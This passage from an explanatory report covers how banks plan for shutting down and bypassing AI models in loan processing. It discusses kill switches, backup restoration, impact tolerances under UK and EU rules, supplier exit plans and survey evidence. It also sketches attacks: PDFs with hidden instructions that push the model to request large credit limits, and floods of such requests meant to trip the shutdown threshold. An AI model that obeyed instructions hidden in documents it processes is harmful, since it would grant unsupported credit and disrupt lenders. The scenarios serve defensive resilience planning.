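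Restoring the store from a backup works only if the copy is older than the attack. If the bank keeps nightly copies for 30 days and the attacker changed the policy 40 days ago, every copy has the wrong ratio. When banks restore backups on their own systems, DORA requires them to use systems physically and logically separate from the original. They must also check and reconcile the recovered data. Separation keeps an intruder out of the restored system, but the bank has to compare the policy with a copy the pipeline can't change, such as the signed version held by the credit committee, to find the wrong ratio.

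An attacker might also want to make the bank use its bypass, either to extort the bank or to have a tired officer read the next application. Under the example plan, more than 20 refused requests in an hour justify a shutdown. An attacker could send 21 PDFs, each with a hidden instruction to request a limit of £2 million. If the model follows the instructions, the rules refuse every request, but the bank may still shut down the pipeline. At the larger lender, a one-day shutdown every 16 working days would be enough to maintain a permanent backlog.

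The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record that some members of the Bank's forum with industry asked in February whether shutting off one system with a kill switch could also impede payments across the financial system.

Successful attacks, such as a limit increase that the bank's own figures don't support, should therefore be the main trigger for a full stop. Refused requests are still a warning, since they may mean someone has learned to control the model. Software could respond to them by blocking the senders and switching off step 5, leaving the full stop to the duty manager. Waiting for the duty manager is less dangerous once the model can't change limits, though officers would have to treat its memos with suspicion in the meantime.

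### How much disruption regulators accept

UK banks have to decide in advance how long they can tolerate losing an important service. *Operational resilience*, guidance from the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), calls this limit an impact tolerance. It must specify a length of time, and banks must also consider adding other measures, such as the volume of transactions. Under the PRA's *Operational Resilience Requirements*, banks had until March 31, 2025 to make sure they could stay within their tolerances during a severe but plausible disruption.

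Suppose the larger lender sets its tolerance at two days of handling less than 40% of its normal applications. Its staff can handle 25% without the model, so a three-day shutdown would exceed the tolerance. To stay within it, the lender would need to handle 800 applications a day without the model, through more staff, fixed rules or both.

The requirement covers only important business services, those whose disruption could threaten the bank's safety or, for some firms, UK financial stability. Drafting credit memos is internal work, so it wouldn't count as one by itself. But if an important service depends on that drafting, the bank has to include it in its testing. A bank might reasonably decide that payments are an important business service but that raising small companies' credit limits isn't.

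An impact tolerance doesn't oblige a bank to keep using a model it distrusts. The PRA accepts that continuing a service can do more harm than suspending it, for instance when a bank can't be sure its data are correct. Under the FCA's *SYSC 15A Operational resilience*, a bank should usually resume a degraded service only if the benefits outweigh the drawbacks of waiting for a full repair. The same test can help a bank decide whether to restart the loan pipeline with some of its functions switched off.

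Banks also need exit plans for leaving a supplier. The PRA expects these to distinguish a planned departure from a "stressed exit", such as one that follows a supplier's insolvency. Banks should start work on them before they sign the contract, and decide who can activate them. The EU and UK requirements are similar in outline:

| | EU, under DORA | UK |
|---|---|---|
| Tolerable disruption | Banks analyse their tolerance for technology disruptions | Banks set a maximum for each important business service |
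| Testing | Continuity plans at least once a year, including switches to backup systems | Regular tests, with scenarios such as manipulated data and the loss of a supplier |
| Which suppliers need an exit plan | Those supporting critical or important functions | Those in material outsourcing arrangements |
| Where the work can go | Another provider or back in-house | Another provider, back in-house or any other viable method |
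| Help from the old supplier | Contracts must provide for an adequate transition period | Banks should consider temporary measures, such as continued use after termination |

A bank with these plans still needs a bypass arrangement. Moving to a new supplier can take months, and the lender has 2,000 more applications to process tomorrow. The PRA treats the stressed exit as a last resort, for disruption that other continuity measures can't manage. A transition period also helps little if the old supplier has gone bankrupt or a government has ordered it to stop.

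### What banks have ready

The most direct evidence of bypass arrangements comes from the Reuters story in November. One source said that US banks were testing backup processes for loan processing, fraud detection and financial-crime reviews, because shutting down an agent can disrupt operations. Four sources said that banks were reviewing kill switches. The story doesn't report how much work the backup processes could handle or how the tests went.

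The three functions need different fallbacks. A loan application can wait a few days for an officer. A card payment needs an answer within seconds, so the fallback for fraud detection has to be automatic. Without one, the bank would have to let payments through unchecked or block them. Financial-crime reviews can often wait, but like loan applications, they pile up.

In June 2026, Reuters reported that US examiners from the OCC and the Federal Reserve were asking banks about kill switches, who has the authority to intervene, and contingency plans for failures (*Bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*, The Daily Record). One of Reuters' three sources said examiners also asked whether banks could leave a supplier after a security breach. The examiners were gathering information, not setting new requirements.

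The most widely quoted figure on kill switches is misleading. Wolters Kluwer's *AI Risk and Governance Index* (2026) asked 230 US banking professionals in April in which area of AI incident response their institution was "least prepared". About 34% chose kill-switch procedures and 38% chose reporting AI failures to regulators. The rest chose compensating customers or preparing for adversarial attacks. The report added the first two figures to get 72%, and American Banker's headline presented this as the share of banks that lack kill switches and failure reporting. Wolters Kluwer's press release (2026) also said the 34% had reported that kill-switch procedures "aren't in place", which the survey hadn't asked.

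The 34% doesn't measure how many banks lack a kill switch. Respondents from well-prepared banks still had to name their weakest area, while those from banks with no kill switch might have chosen regulatory reporting because it was worse. Several respondents may also have worked for the same bank. The survey is decent evidence that many bankers worry about stopping a faulty model, but it had no question about fallback capacity, so it doesn't show whether their banks could keep lending afterwards. On a separate question about suppliers, 21% of respondents named the lack of an exit strategy as the dependency that posed the greatest systemic risk to their AI operations.

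Sumeet Chabria, a former technology executive at Bank of America, told American Banker that an untested kill switch "isn't a control". He said banks need a rehearsed plan that covers the trigger, the fallback, who has authority, and who informs the regulator and customers.

The Bank of England is considering whether banks also need help from one another. In June, its deputy governor Sarah Breeden described "enhanced recovery", in which one bank could take over another's basic functions during a disruption (Seers, 2026, for Reuters). She also raised the possibility of kill switches that would limit or stop trading across a market if AI systems malfunctioned. Enhanced recovery could help a bank whose own staff can't cope, provided the second bank has spare capacity, which it won't have if both banks use the same model and the same attack works on both.
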